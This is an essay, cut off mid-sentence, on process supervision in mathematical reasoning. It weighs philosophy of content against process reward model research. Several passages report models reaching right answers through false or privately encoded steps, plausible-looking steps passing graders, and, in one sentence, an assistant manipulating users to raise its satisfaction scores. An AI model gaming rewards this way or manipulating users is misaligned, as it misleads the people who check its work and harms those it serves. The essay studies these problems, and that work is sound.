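# Do Step-Level Rewards Give Reasoning Steps Their Own Correctness Conditions? Process Supervision in Mathematical Reasoning

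## Reasoning steps, rewards and correctness conditions

Process supervision trains language models by giving feedback on each step of a solution, not only on the final answer. Most of the research on it concerns mathematics. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting one fragment of a word after another, solves harder problems when it writes out its working first, and a trainer can then mark the working as well as the answer. Each mark is a number or a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". A pupil who writes "25 is a quarter of 100" makes a claim that is right or wrong depending on how 25 and 100 are related. The question, for the philosophy of language as much as for machine learning, is whether rewarding individual steps gives a model's written line a standard of that kind, or only a record of what satisfied a grader or led to the right answer.

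### The generator and the reward model

A step is one written unit of a solution, usually a line or a short paragraph, and the layout of the text determines where it begins and ends. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treated a solution as a series of lines with the answer on the last. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on its own line so that software could find it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divided the text at blank lines. So a step need not be one claim, or a claim at all. For example, a solution shown in Lightman and colleagues' grading interface contains the line "Let's call the numerator x", which is a choice of notation and is neither true nor false.

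Researchers can use step labels to train either the generator, which is the language model that writes the solution, or a reward model, which reads a solution and returns a score. The reward model is a second model, usually a language model too. In outcome supervision, it is trained only on labels for whether the final answer is right, and is called an outcome reward model (ORM). A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for the individual steps, which is called process supervision.

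An outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) can be mechanically identical. Uesato and colleagues trained both to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The ORM's target at each step was whether the finished solution reached the reference answer, while the PRM's was whether human annotators judged the steps so far to be correct. An ORM can therefore score every step even if nobody has checked any of them. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines a PRM as any function that divides a solution into segments and assigns each segment a number, with an ORM as the trivial case. The definition does not restrict what the number measures.

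Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to choose among finished solutions. A fixed generator wrote many solutions to each problem, the PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they ranked the solutions by the product of these probabilities. Other work uses the scores to train the generator. In one procedure that Uesato and colleagues tested, the generator produces 96 candidates for each next step and the PRM picks the best, until the solution reaches an answer. The generator then trains on the resulting solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and gave a reward at the end of each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe a loop in which researchers label steps, train a PRM on the labels, use it to guide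 or retrain the generator, and collect better data from the result.

This difference determines which system's outputs could get their meaning from the labels. Lightman and colleagues' generator was not trained on step labels, so it would have written the same steps without them. If the labels gave content to anything, it was to the PRM's verdicts. A case that rewards give content to the steps themselves has to rest on work that uses those rewards to train the system that writes the steps.

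Such work is only part of current practice. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for mathematics in which a fixed rule compares the final answer with a known one and nothing checks the steps. PRMs are still in use, however. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as important for checking solutions, for search and for reinforcement learning, and calls deciding where step labels should come from a fundamental challenge.

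### Five senses of "correct step"

Suppose that a generator has to work out 48 × 25, which is 1200, and writes these four lines.

| Line | True? | Follows from earlier lines? | Moves toward the answer? | Likely to end in 1200? | Would a grader pass it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "25 is a quarter of 100." | Yes | Needs none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. "48 is even." | Yes | Needs none | No | As likely as before | Depends on the instructions |
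| 3. "So 48 × 25 = 4800 ÷ 5." | No | No | No | Only if a later line repairs it | Only by oversight |
| 4. "So the product is 960." | No | Yes, from line 3 | No | Only if a later line repairs it | Perhaps, if the grader looks at line 3 alone |

Truth is the simplest of the five. A line is true when what it states is the case, regardless of the lines around it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey that classifies the criteria in this literature, includes a similar criterion called groundedness, meaning agreement with the information in the problem.

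A step can follow from earlier steps and still be false. Line 4 follows from line 3, since 4800 ÷ 5 is 960, but its conclusion is false. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls this an accumulation error, a step that is valid in itself but rests on a faulty premise. The paper distinguishes it from a native error, such as line 3, where the fault lies in the step itself. A step can also be true without following from earlier ones. If the generator had written "So the product is 1200" after line 3, that line would have been true but would not have followed, and the solution as a whole would have contained a trace error, meaning a right final answer reached with at least one wrong step.

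When people say that a line "follows" from earlier ones, they must mean something narrower than classical entailment, roughly that a reader can get from the earlier lines to this one by a recognised rule and without too large a jump. In classical logic, given the rest of arithmetic, anything follows from line 3, because line 3 contradicts arithmetic, and an arithmetical truth follows from any premise. The acceptable size of a jump is unsettled. Lee and Hockenmaier found no consensus on which trivial inferences a solution may leave out.

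Several papers avoid judging a line like the fourth on its own. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow, which combines two of the senses, and treats the correctness of individual steps after the first error as ill-defined. It instead labels prefixes, each made up of the problem and all the steps up to some point, and a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also works from the position of the first wrong step. This rule is convenient, but oddly, moving "25 is a quarter of 100" from the top of the solution to the bottom changes the label at that line from correct to incorrect, even though the statement is still true.

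Lines 1 and 2 are equally true, but only the first helps. Lee and Hockenmaier call this sort of merit utility, and they distinguish two readings of it. A step may be useful because it belongs to a correct solution, or because the right answer is likely from that point on. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) adopts the second reading and defines the quality of step *t* as

*q*ₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

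where *x* is the problem and *s*₁ to *s*ₜ are the steps so far. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for rewarding the change that a step makes to this likelihood, in effect *q*ₜ − *q*ₜ₋₁. "48 is even" shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Its *q* is high, since the solution is still on course, and the change it makes is close to nothing.

Both numbers depend on the model that finishes the solution. Wang and colleagues estimate a step's potential to lead to the right answer by having a model, the completer, finish the solution several times; each completion is called a rollout. The line "48 × 25 = 36.5² − 11.5²" is true and leads to 1200, but a completer that is poor at squaring decimals will seldom get there. Line 3 may score higher than it should if the completer corrects the slip by starting again. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve the name PRM for a model that judges the current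 step, and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. Others use the terms more loosely. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that research on PRMs does not explicitly separate the two, and that researchers commonly train on labels of one kind and test on labels of the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the PRM as an estimate of whether a step is "useful or correct", but its formula includes only "correct".

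That leaves approval, which a step has if a given grader, with the time and information allowed, would pass it, whether or not it is correct. The labels of Lightman and colleagues came from people who marked steps as positive, negative or neutral under written instructions, so each label most literally records what someone chose with those instructions and limited time. A grader who does the division will not pass line 3, but a tired one might, because "4800 ÷" something is what one expects to see there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a PRM that rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a generator to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Where possible, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker, over judgments of plausibility.

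Deng and colleagues take their step scores from inside a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that sends each fragment of text through a few of its many sub-networks. A step scores well when the model assigns high probability to the sub-networks it selects and that probability varies little within the step. These quantities are useful for training because they mostly correlate with the scores of existing process reward models in the expected direction, but they are defined without reference to truth, inference or the final answer.

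### Correctness conditions and determinate content

A step's correctness condition is what must be the case for the step to be correct. For a line that makes a claim, the natural candidate is its truth condition. Line 4, for example, is correct if and only if 48 × 25 is 960. The product is 1,200, so the line is false, but it still has a correctness condition, since a line without one could not be false. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a sentence or a mental state represents as being so, and anything with content of this kind has a correctness condition. But something can have a correctness condition without having content. A chess move can be good or bad depending on the conditions, but it is not about anything. So even if step rewards supply a standard for steps, a further argument is needed to show that the steps have content.

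Content is determinate when the facts about a system's use and training single out one correctness condition. For example, a smoke alarm's sounding might mean that there is a fire, that there is smoke, or that particles of some sort have entered the sensor. The three may occur together for years. But if burnt toast sets off the alarm, it is wrong on the first reading and right on the other two. If nothing about how people designed, installed and rely on the alarm settles which reading is correct, its content is indeterminate. The same problem arises for step labels. In a clean solution, nearly every line is correct in all five senses, so it takes lines like the second and fourth above to distinguish the senses.

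Unlike alarms, reasoning steps consist of English and mathematical notation, which already mean something to the people who read them. By that public standard, line 1 is true and line 4 is false, however the generator was trained. The open question is whether a line also has its own correctness condition as the generator produces and uses it, one that the training helped to fix. Philosophers have at least two ways of deriving such conditions. In success semantics, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. Teleosemantics holds that a state's content depends on what selection or training shaped that state, or the system that makes or uses it, to do.

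Which of the five senses, if any, does step reward attach to a step, and is that enough for the step to have determinate content?

These questions come from outside the machine-learning papers, which define labels to train and test models and offer no theory of meaning. The papers can reasonably leave the questions open, but they still rely on some prior notion of a correct step. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. They concede that this definition introduces some noise, and they compare it with the ORM, which gives the highest score to a right answer even when it was reached by bad reasoning. A label can be noisy only if it is meant to measure something, and here that seems to be good reasoning, which the definition does not mention.

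## What a step means when only the final answer is rewarded

Rewarding only the final answer might be enough to give each step before it a correctness condition, in which case step rewards would add little. Generators get more answers right when they write out their working, so the steps seem to help produce the answer, and a false step usually makes a correct answer less likely. One philosophical theory of content starts from this connection between truth and success.

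### Success semantics

Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, traces the theory to a remark that Frank Ramsey made in 1927 about a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey proposed that a set of actions of this kind might count as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. J. T. Whyte turned the remark into a general theory in 1990. Whyte identified the truth condition of a belief with whatever "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire" by the action that the belief and the desire would together cause. Written out, the truth condition of a belief *B* is the condition *P* such that

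for every desire *D*, if *P* holds, then the action that *B* and *D* would together cause fulfils *D*.

*P* has to be the weakest such condition, since anything that entails *P* would guarantee success as well.

The most important words in the principle are "any desire". Someone who believes that there is water in a flask may drink from it, water a plant with it or pour it on a fire, and all three actions require water in the flask. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, defend the same principle and stress that the truth condition is whatever stays constant across goals. They count the actions that a belief would lead to as well as those it does lead to. A single success is weak evidence that a belief is true, because two errors can cancel out. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of a traveller who wrongly believes that the four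 o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because the traveller's watch is an hour fast.

Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that true beliefs do not guarantee success, partly because a belief leads to action only in combination with other beliefs. A person may be right about the water in a bottle and still go thirsty because of a false belief about how the cap opens. Defenders of the theory answer with what Nanay describes as simultaneous equations. Suppose that belief *B*₁ leads to one action together with *B*₂ and *B*₃, and to another together with *B*₄ and *B*₅. Then the content of *B*₁ is the condition that guarantees the success of the first action if *B*₂ and *B*₃ are true, of the second if *B*₄ and *B*₅ are true, and so on for every action *B*₁ helps produce.

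Rumfitt (2016), in *Tempered Pragmatism*, examines a version of this reply by D. H. Mellor. A man walks to a pub for a cider because he believes that the pub is open and that it has cider. The walk succeeds only if both beliefs are true, so it cannot show which belief is about opening hours and which is about cider. Mellor answers that the beliefs have different effects in other cases. Combined with a desire for beer, the belief that the pub is open would also cause a walk there, but the belief that it has cider would not. Rumfitt still rejects the theory. Mellor has to say that the truth of a belief is necessary and sufficient for success "in its circumstances". If those are defined as the circumstances in which truth and success go together, the claim is trivial. Rumfitt argues that the claim is false if they are defined independently, as Mellor seems to intend.

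The other part of Brandom's objection is that an action may fail because of something the agent does not know, even if every belief behind it is true. For example, someone may reach for a glass without knowing that it is glued to the table. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way, so one of this person's beliefs was false. Nanay finds this reply either unconvincing or empty. People often act without being sure of success, so it is doubtful that they have such a belief. And if the belief is defined as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, it guarantees success only by definition.

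Dokic and Engel treat the extra beliefs as implicit. The drinker need not have considered whether the glass was glued down, as long as the experience of acting would justify the belief that it was free if the drinker formed that belief. González de Prado Salas replies that this gives the theory implicit beliefs in the wrong cases. Lifting the glass justifies the belief that nobody had glued it down. But the theory needs the drinker to hold that belief falsely when the glass doesn't move, and a failed attempt to lift it doesn't justify the belief.

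Nanay replaces the guarantee of success with a higher probability of success. He applies the theory only to "pragmatic representations", the states that directly guide a movement such as reaching for an apple. Such a state is correct under the condition that makes the movement more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. This resembles the step score in *Rewarding Progress*, which measures how much a step changes the likelihood of a right answer. González de Prado Salas objects that far too many conditions raise the probability of success. A frog shooting its tongue at a fly is more likely to catch it if the fly is in the frog's own hemisphere, and also if the fly is slightly to the right of where the frog aims, since its tongue can miss the spot it aims at. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most does not help, because that condition includes the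 absence of wind, falling leaves and everything else that might get in the way.

González de Prado Salas's verdict on the approach rests on the same open-ended list of obstacles. A cook who believes that the water is boiling may put pasta in it or use it to calibrate a thermometer. Rotten pasta spoils only the first action and salt only the second, so comparing the two actions removes both obstacles from the content of the belief. Very low air pressure would spoil both actions, so comparing them does not remove it. There may always be some obstacle common to everything the agent is disposed to do, and the problem is worse for agents that do fewer kinds of thing. González de Prado Salas thinks that critics go too far when they call the theory vacuous, since comparing actions does yield information, but he doubts that it ever yields the truth condition of a single belief.

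### One answer and many steps

To apply the theory to a generator, we can let a written step stand for the belief, the text the generator writes after it for the action, and a right answer for the fulfilled desire. The comparison makes sense even if the generator has no beliefs or desires. It goes beyond what Ramsey intended, because he left out beliefs that people express in words or other symbols, but Whyte's general version does not exclude them.

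The fit is poor in two respects. First, Whyte's principle isolates a truth condition by varying the desire, but a trainer who checks only final answers supplies a single goal. Second, true lines of arithmetic are true in every possible situation. If a truth condition is a set of possible situations, as González de Prado Salas and the philosophers he discusses assume, then "25 is a quarter of 100" has the same truth condition as "48 × 100 is 4800" and every other true line of arithmetic. Mellor offered his theory only for contingent beliefs, those that could have been false.

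Word problems ease this second difficulty. "She has 12 marbles left" is true in some problems and false in others, so we can ask in which problems the text after it reaches the right answer. We can treat a line of pure calculation the same way if we read it as a claim about the quantity that this problem calls for at this point. So the theory can at least be stated for steps, with different problems taking the place of different desires.

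Now take an ordinary solution to 48 × 25.

1. "25 is a quarter of 100."
2. "48 × 100 = 4800."
3. "4800 ÷ 4 = 1200."

The trainer compares 1200 with the known answer and gives one reward for all three lines, without judging each line separately. A generator that wrote "48 × 100 = 4900" and then "4900 ÷ 4 = 1200" would earn the same reward, because the final answer is correct even though both steps are wrong.

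A defender of success semantics can reply that training averages out lucky pairs of errors like this one, because they will not recur across thousands of problems. This is right about errors that cancel by luck, but the reply fails if the errors cancel systematically.

### A generator that adds one

A relabelling argument, which none of these philosophers gives, makes the point exact. Suppose a generator works like an ordinary one, except that it adds 1 to every intermediate quantity when writing it down and subtracts 1 when reading it back. It leaves the numbers in the problem and the final answer unchanged. Its solution to 48 × 25 contains the lines "48 × 100 = 4801" and "4801 ÷ 4 = 1200". Both lines are false as anyone else would read them, but the final answer is correct.

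Call the ordinary generator *G* and the other one *G*⁺. For any step *s*, let *F*(*s*) be the same step with 1 added to each intermediate quantity. As before, *x* is the problem. *G*⁺ satisfies, at every step *t*,

Pr(*F*(*s*ₜ) | *x*, *F*(*s*₁), …, *F*(*s*ₜ₋₁)) under *G*⁺ = Pr(*s*ₜ | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁) under *G*.

Multiplying over the steps, *G*⁺ writes the relabelled version of any solution exactly as often as *G* writes the original. *F* is reversible and does not touch the answer, so summing over all the solutions that end in a given answer *a* yields

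Pr(*a* | *x*) under *G*⁺ = Pr(*a* | *x*) under *G*.

A final-answer reward depends only on *x* and *a*. The two generators therefore have the same expected reward on every problem, so the rewards don't favour the one whose lines are true, however many problems the trainer uses. Any reversible rule would work as well as adding 1, provided that the generator uses the same rule to write and read its lines.

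According to success semantics, the content of a step is whatever has to be true for the text after it to reach the right answer. After writing "48 × 100 = 4801", *G*⁺ will subtract 1, so the quantity has to be 4800. On this theory, then, "4801" means 4800 when *G*⁺ writes it, and the line is true. So the argument leaves open that the steps of *G*⁺ have content. It shows that final-answer reward constrains how writing and reading fit together, but not which code they use. A step can meet whatever standard the generator's use gives it and still be false by the standard of everyone who reads it.

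Hilary Putnam's permutation argument has a similar structure. Putnam observed that one can change which objects a language's words refer to, and adjust what its predicates apply to to compensate, without changing any sentence's truth value. The truth of whole sentences therefore does not determine what the words refer to. Here, the final answer corresponds to the whole sentence, and the intermediate lines to the words.

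Putnam, though, keeps the text and changes the interpretation, whereas *G* and *G*⁺ write visibly different texts. A version closer to Putnam's would keep the ordinary solution and reinterpret it. In line 2, "4800" would refer to 4799 and "×" would mean "multiply and subtract 1", and in line 3, "÷ 4" would mean "add 1 and divide by 4". Every line would still be true and the answer would still be 1200. This version is harder to defeat, because it also applies to generators whose working looks perfect. But it arguably proves too much, since it applies equally to a schoolchild's working. The argument from *G*⁺ assumes less, because it concerns two systems that would behave differently, and it bears on rewards in particular.

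How much it matters in practice depends on three things. The first is where generators come from. Before anyone rewards it, a language model has trained on a great deal of ordinary text, in which "4800" follows "48 × 100 =" and "4801" hardly ever does. Equal reward does not mean that training is equally likely to arrive at either generator. A model that starts with the ordinary notation gets no push away from it, so it will probably keep it. But then the pretraining text supplies the notation and the reward merely leaves it in place. (On some views the lines have their ordinary meaning anyway, because they belong to a public language.)

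Reuse of steps across problems is a second limit. "25 is a quarter of 100" also helps with 12 × 25, but "48 × 100 = 4800" does not, so over many problems the two lines contribute differently to success, like Mellor's two beliefs about the pub. Reuse rules out a generator that writes 4801 in one problem and fails to subtract 1 in the next, but not *G*⁺, which subtracts 1 every time. Reuse can help to show what a line does for a given generator, but González de Prado Salas's worry about agents with few kinds of action applies with some force to a system whose only action is to write more text on the way to an answer.

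Finally, *G*⁺ must do an extra addition and subtraction at each step to use its private code, and a network with limited capacity would do better to devote that capacity to the problem. This is a good reason not to expect *G*⁺ itself, but it doesn't rule out codes that take less computation than careful English. If nothing depends on whether a sentence is well formed or strictly true, a generator may stop writing such sentences, as one did in an early experiment.

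### Uesato and colleagues' comparison

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they described as the first comprehensive comparison of outcome-based and process-based training on a natural-language task. They used a base model with 70 billion parameters and tested it on GSM8K, grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They reported the share of wrong final answers and, separately, the rate of trace errors (mistakes in the reasoning steps) among solutions with right answers. The models are old, but few later studies have separated these two kinds of error so cleanly.

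In the most outcome-based setup, the researchers prompted the generator with five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right answer without checking the steps, trained the generator on them, and repeated the process. In the most process-based setup, they trained the generator to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. For testing, each generator again wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers either took a majority vote on the answer and picked a random solution that gave it, or used a reward model's scores to decide.

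To train and test reward models on steps, they also collected 9,856 human step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, roughly a step that was wrong or that would have to be undone to reach the right answer.

| How the generator trained | How a test solution was chosen | Trace error, % (range) | Final-answer error, % |
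|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Imitation, then right answers only | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Right answers only | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
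| Five examples, then solutions the ORM preferred | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Imitation, then solutions the ORM preferred | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Imitation, then steps the PRM preferred | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

The main result is in the first two rows. The two generators got almost the same share of answers wrong, but among solutions with right answers, 19.8% had a wrong step when the generator was trained on answers alone, compared with 11.4% when it was trained by imitation. We would expect this difference if the reward didn't constrain the steps.

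These ranges call for some caution because the raters often disagreed and each rate comes from just 200 problems. The lower figure counts an error only if both raters found one, and the upper figure counts it if either did. For the generator trained on answers alone, both raters found an error in about 8% of solutions, and only one did in about another 24%. Still, the imitator has lower error rates at both ends of the range, 4.8% against 7.9% and 18.0% against 31.7%. Uesato and colleagues note, however, that the rise from 11.4% to 12.1% in the third row is not statistically significant.

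One solution reaches the right answer through faulty steps. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The generator correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, but then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 is 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, and they note that training that rewards only the final answer can produce steps that need not be correct in ordinary English.

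The sentence "there are 2 days in a day" is absurd if read as ordinary English. In the calculation, it plays the same role as "there are 2 days in the period", and success semantics would presumably assign it that meaning. This is close to *G*⁺, although nobody designed it. The English departed from its ordinary meaning but the arithmetic did not, perhaps because a wrong product usually makes the final answer wrong.

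None of this tests rewards for steps, since imitation involves no grading. The PRM does grade steps, but the results suggest that a generator can learn good steps without step labels. The generator's trace error was 3.4% when it trained on outputs selected by the ORM and 3.8% when it trained on steps selected by the PRM, a difference within the noise. The generator that started from five examples, without step labels, had a trace error of 12.4% when it trained directly on right answers and 5.5% when it trained on the ORM's selections.

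Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM had learned to judge the steps themselves, even though its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct. On a validation set of 162 solutions and 913 steps, its predictions agreed with the outcome labels on 77% of steps and with the human step labels on 85%. They suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a good step than to check the final answer by working it out internally.

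The choice of problems could explain part of this result. The annotated solutions came from problems that the imitating generator mostly got wrong, so many good early lines belonged to solutions that failed later. An ORM given only those early lines will predict success, which matches the human label but not the outcome. This cannot fully explain the result, because Uesato and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at the last step, after which nothing more can go wrong.

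So final-answer labels can teach a model to pick out correct steps. This is the best evidence against the suggestion that rewarding only outcomes leaves steps without a standard, but it depends on the solutions being in ordinary notation. If someone trained an ORM on the solutions of *G*⁺, the outcome labels would be the same line for line, and the ORM would learn to give "48 × 100 = 4801" a high score, which a human grader would not. In the experiment, the generator wrote in ordinary notation, and the ORM was itself a language model that had learned this notation in pretraining. The labels helped it find good steps written in that notation.

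Uesato and colleagues also warn against generalising from mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers and the two kinds of label therefore tend to coincide. The labels may differ in other domains. For example, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

### Right answers by wrong steps in later models

Even within mathematics, right answers and sound reasoning coincide less often on harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students with competition experience check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. On 146 competition problems that ask for an answer, the models got 117 right (80.1%), but the annotators found the reasoning sound in only 58 of those (39.7% of all 146). For problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models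 gave 13 right answers but no sound solutions.

These figures are much higher than those of 2022, but they do not show that steps have got worse. The problems are far harder, and Guo and colleagues use a stricter test, in which every step must follow from the problem and the earlier steps without gaps. One of their error types is the solution by guess, where a model tries a few cases, finds a pattern and states it as the general result. Every line of such a solution may be true, but the last is unsupported, and a check on the final answer does not require support.

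Their test depends on expert judgment. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a synthetic benchmark of grade-school problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a manatee. Each line of a solution defines one quantity in terms of earlier ones, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. A program can then check whether each line uses names already defined, uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes, and calculates correctly. It can also check whether the solution ends with the quantity asked for.

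In one experiment, researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters each, from scratch on valid solutions of up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, right answers and valid solutions nearly coincided. On problems of 23 operations, the models got 58.0% of answers right, but 31.6% of those right answers came with an invalid solution. More than half of the invalid solutions had correct form and arithmetic and failed only because some line used the wrong quantities.

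The 31.6% needs careful reading because answers can take only 23 values, and a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. Bad working therefore reaches the right answer by chance more often than in ordinary arithmetic. The check also rejects some correct lines. In an example from Puduppully and colleagues, the problem states that two quantities are equal, and a line fails if it adds one of them where the check prescribes the other, even though its value is right and a reader could justify it. The check is lenient in one respect, since it ignores whether a line should have added or multiplied. Still, the result shows that training only on valid steps does not ensure valid steps on harder problems, even where the answers are right.

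### Training on the wrong working

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also took part in the iGSM study, has gone further and trained models on working that is wrong from the start. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch on mazes in a 30 by 30 grid. The models learned to write the working and then the path. The working was a log of the squares considered by A\*, a standard search algorithm that finds the shortest path by exploring the most promising squares first.

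Some of the models were trained on swapped logs, each taken from a different maze. These models never learned to write a log that matched the maze they were given. Yet they solved about as many mazes as the models trained on correct logs, and did better on kinds of maze that were not in the training data. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, concludes that the meaning of the intermediate text may not matter for accuracy, and that a consistent pattern the model can fit may help instead.

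The iGSM results make that conclusion look too broad. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on problems paired with solutions to other problems, the models never wrote a valid solution but still got 82% of answers right on problems of the size they had trained on. Most of these correct answers were on short problems. The models answered nearly all problems of up to four operations correctly, but only about 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen. On problems longer than those in training, their accuracy fell to between 16% and 20%, hardly better than always answering zero, while a model trained on valid solutions scored 83.3% at 20 operations. A network can probably solve a short problem without using its written working, so it doesn't matter if the working is about something else, but it probably needs the working for a long problem. It is unclear why swapped logs did no such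 harm in mazes.

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the training solutions more mildly, by shuffling some of the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and this had a different effect.

| Training solutions | Right answers at 15 operations, % | At 20 operations, % | At 23 operations, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
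| 30% shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with another problem's | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

With a 10% shuffle the models did as well as with valid solutions, even on the longer problems, although none of the solutions they wrote passed the check. (The differences of a point or two in their favour mean little, since the figures for valid solutions come from a single training run.)

The shuffled solutions are better evidence about content than the text taken from other problems. Text from another problem carries no information about this one, so no rule could translate it back into a correct solution, and it is hard to see what its lines could be true of on success semantics. A lightly shuffled solution still contains most of the information in a valid one, and the model apparently learned to use it in shuffled form, much as *G*⁺ uses 4801. The shuffled lines fail every public test but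 still help the model reach the right answer, until the shuffling destroys too much information.

The group's own papers offer its critics several replies. Puduppully and colleagues say that useful reasoning may still have taken place inside the network when the written solution is invalid, and that they did not measure whether the text records the computation behind the answer. The models are small and had not been trained on language beforehand, so they had no ordinary meanings to preserve. The swapped and shuffled models learned by imitating text, so they are evidence of what working a model can succeed with, but only indirect evidence of what a final-answer reward would lead it to write.

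Valmeekam and colleagues gave their maze models further training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem, and rewarded only the solutions. The models solved more mazes, but their logs did not become consistently more valid. In some cases, models first trained on correct logs produced fewer valid logs afterwards. Models first trained on swapped logs also solved more mazes, but kept producing logs for the wrong maze.

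## What human graders are asked when they label a step

A final-answer reward treats "48 × 100 = 4800" and "48 × 100 = 4801" alike as long as the generator uses the line consistently when writing and reading it. A human grader reads both lines as ordinary arithmetic and marks the second wrong, so human step labels add a public standard that a final-answer check lacks. That standard depends on what researchers tell the graders to look for. Their labelling rules are the closest thing in this literature to a definition of a correct step, and they can be compared as definitions.

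### Two conditions joined by "or"

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake". They defined this as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Either condition is enough to fail a step, so a step passes only if it avoids both:

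major mistake = states something incorrect, or has to be undone

acceptable step = states nothing incorrect, and does not have to be undone.

A generated solution to a problem about a leaking boat contains an error of the first kind. The boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that Julia rows. The solution first gives this rate correctly, then wrongly gives it as 0.2 litres for every ten feet.

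The condition about undoing covers lines that send the solver the wrong way without being false. For example, "Next we multiply the two totals" is a plan, which is neither true nor false. If the problem calls for adding the totals, the solver has to withdraw the plan. True statements, strictly speaking, never have to be undone, because later lines can ignore them. So this half of the definition matters mainly for plans, choices of what to count, and other lines that commit the solver to something. It also makes the label depend on the solution the annotator has in mind, whereas a false statement is false whatever the solver is trying to reach.

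### Two accounts of a neutral step

Lightman and colleagues had graders label each step positive, neutral or negative, but their paper defines "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, a neutral label indicates ambiguity. A grader might give it to a step that is subtly misleading, or to a poor suggestion that is technically valid, and the researchers could decide later whether to count such steps as passes or failures. The appendix on labelling instead defines a neutral step as one that is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, with any computation easy to verify. Under this definition, a positive step has all these qualities and also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative.

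A subtly misleading line is neutral on the first account but probably negative on the second, since it is hard to call such a line reasonable. The appendix seems the better guide to what graders did. In an example published with the data, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the solution opens by restating this aim. The grader marked that line neutral because it was not incorrect but made no progress. The next line also got a neutral label, although it proposes the method that solves the problem, factoring both numbers into primes.

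### "Great", "Okay" and "Bad"

Lightman and colleagues collected about 95% of their labels in a second phase, and released the instructions that graders worked from. These use the words "Great", "Okay" and "Bad" for positive, neutral and negative. A Great step has to meet four conditions:

- Correct: nothing that the step states is wrong.
- Verifiable: the grader can confirm it in about 30 seconds, with a calculator for simple sums or a quick web search for a theorem.
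- Appropriate: it fits the steps before it.
- Insightful: it is something that a smart person might reasonably try.

An Okay step is correct, verifiable and appropriate but adds nothing of substance, like a remark that the problem is hard. A step is Bad if it states anything wrong, is gibberish, goes in circles, heads for an obvious dead end or relies on a missing picture. A true step is also Bad if the grader would need pencil and paper to check it, because it then counts as not explained well enough.

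Write *C*, *V*, *A* and *I* for the four conditions, and let *A* also cover whether the step is a reasonable thing to do. The rule is then:

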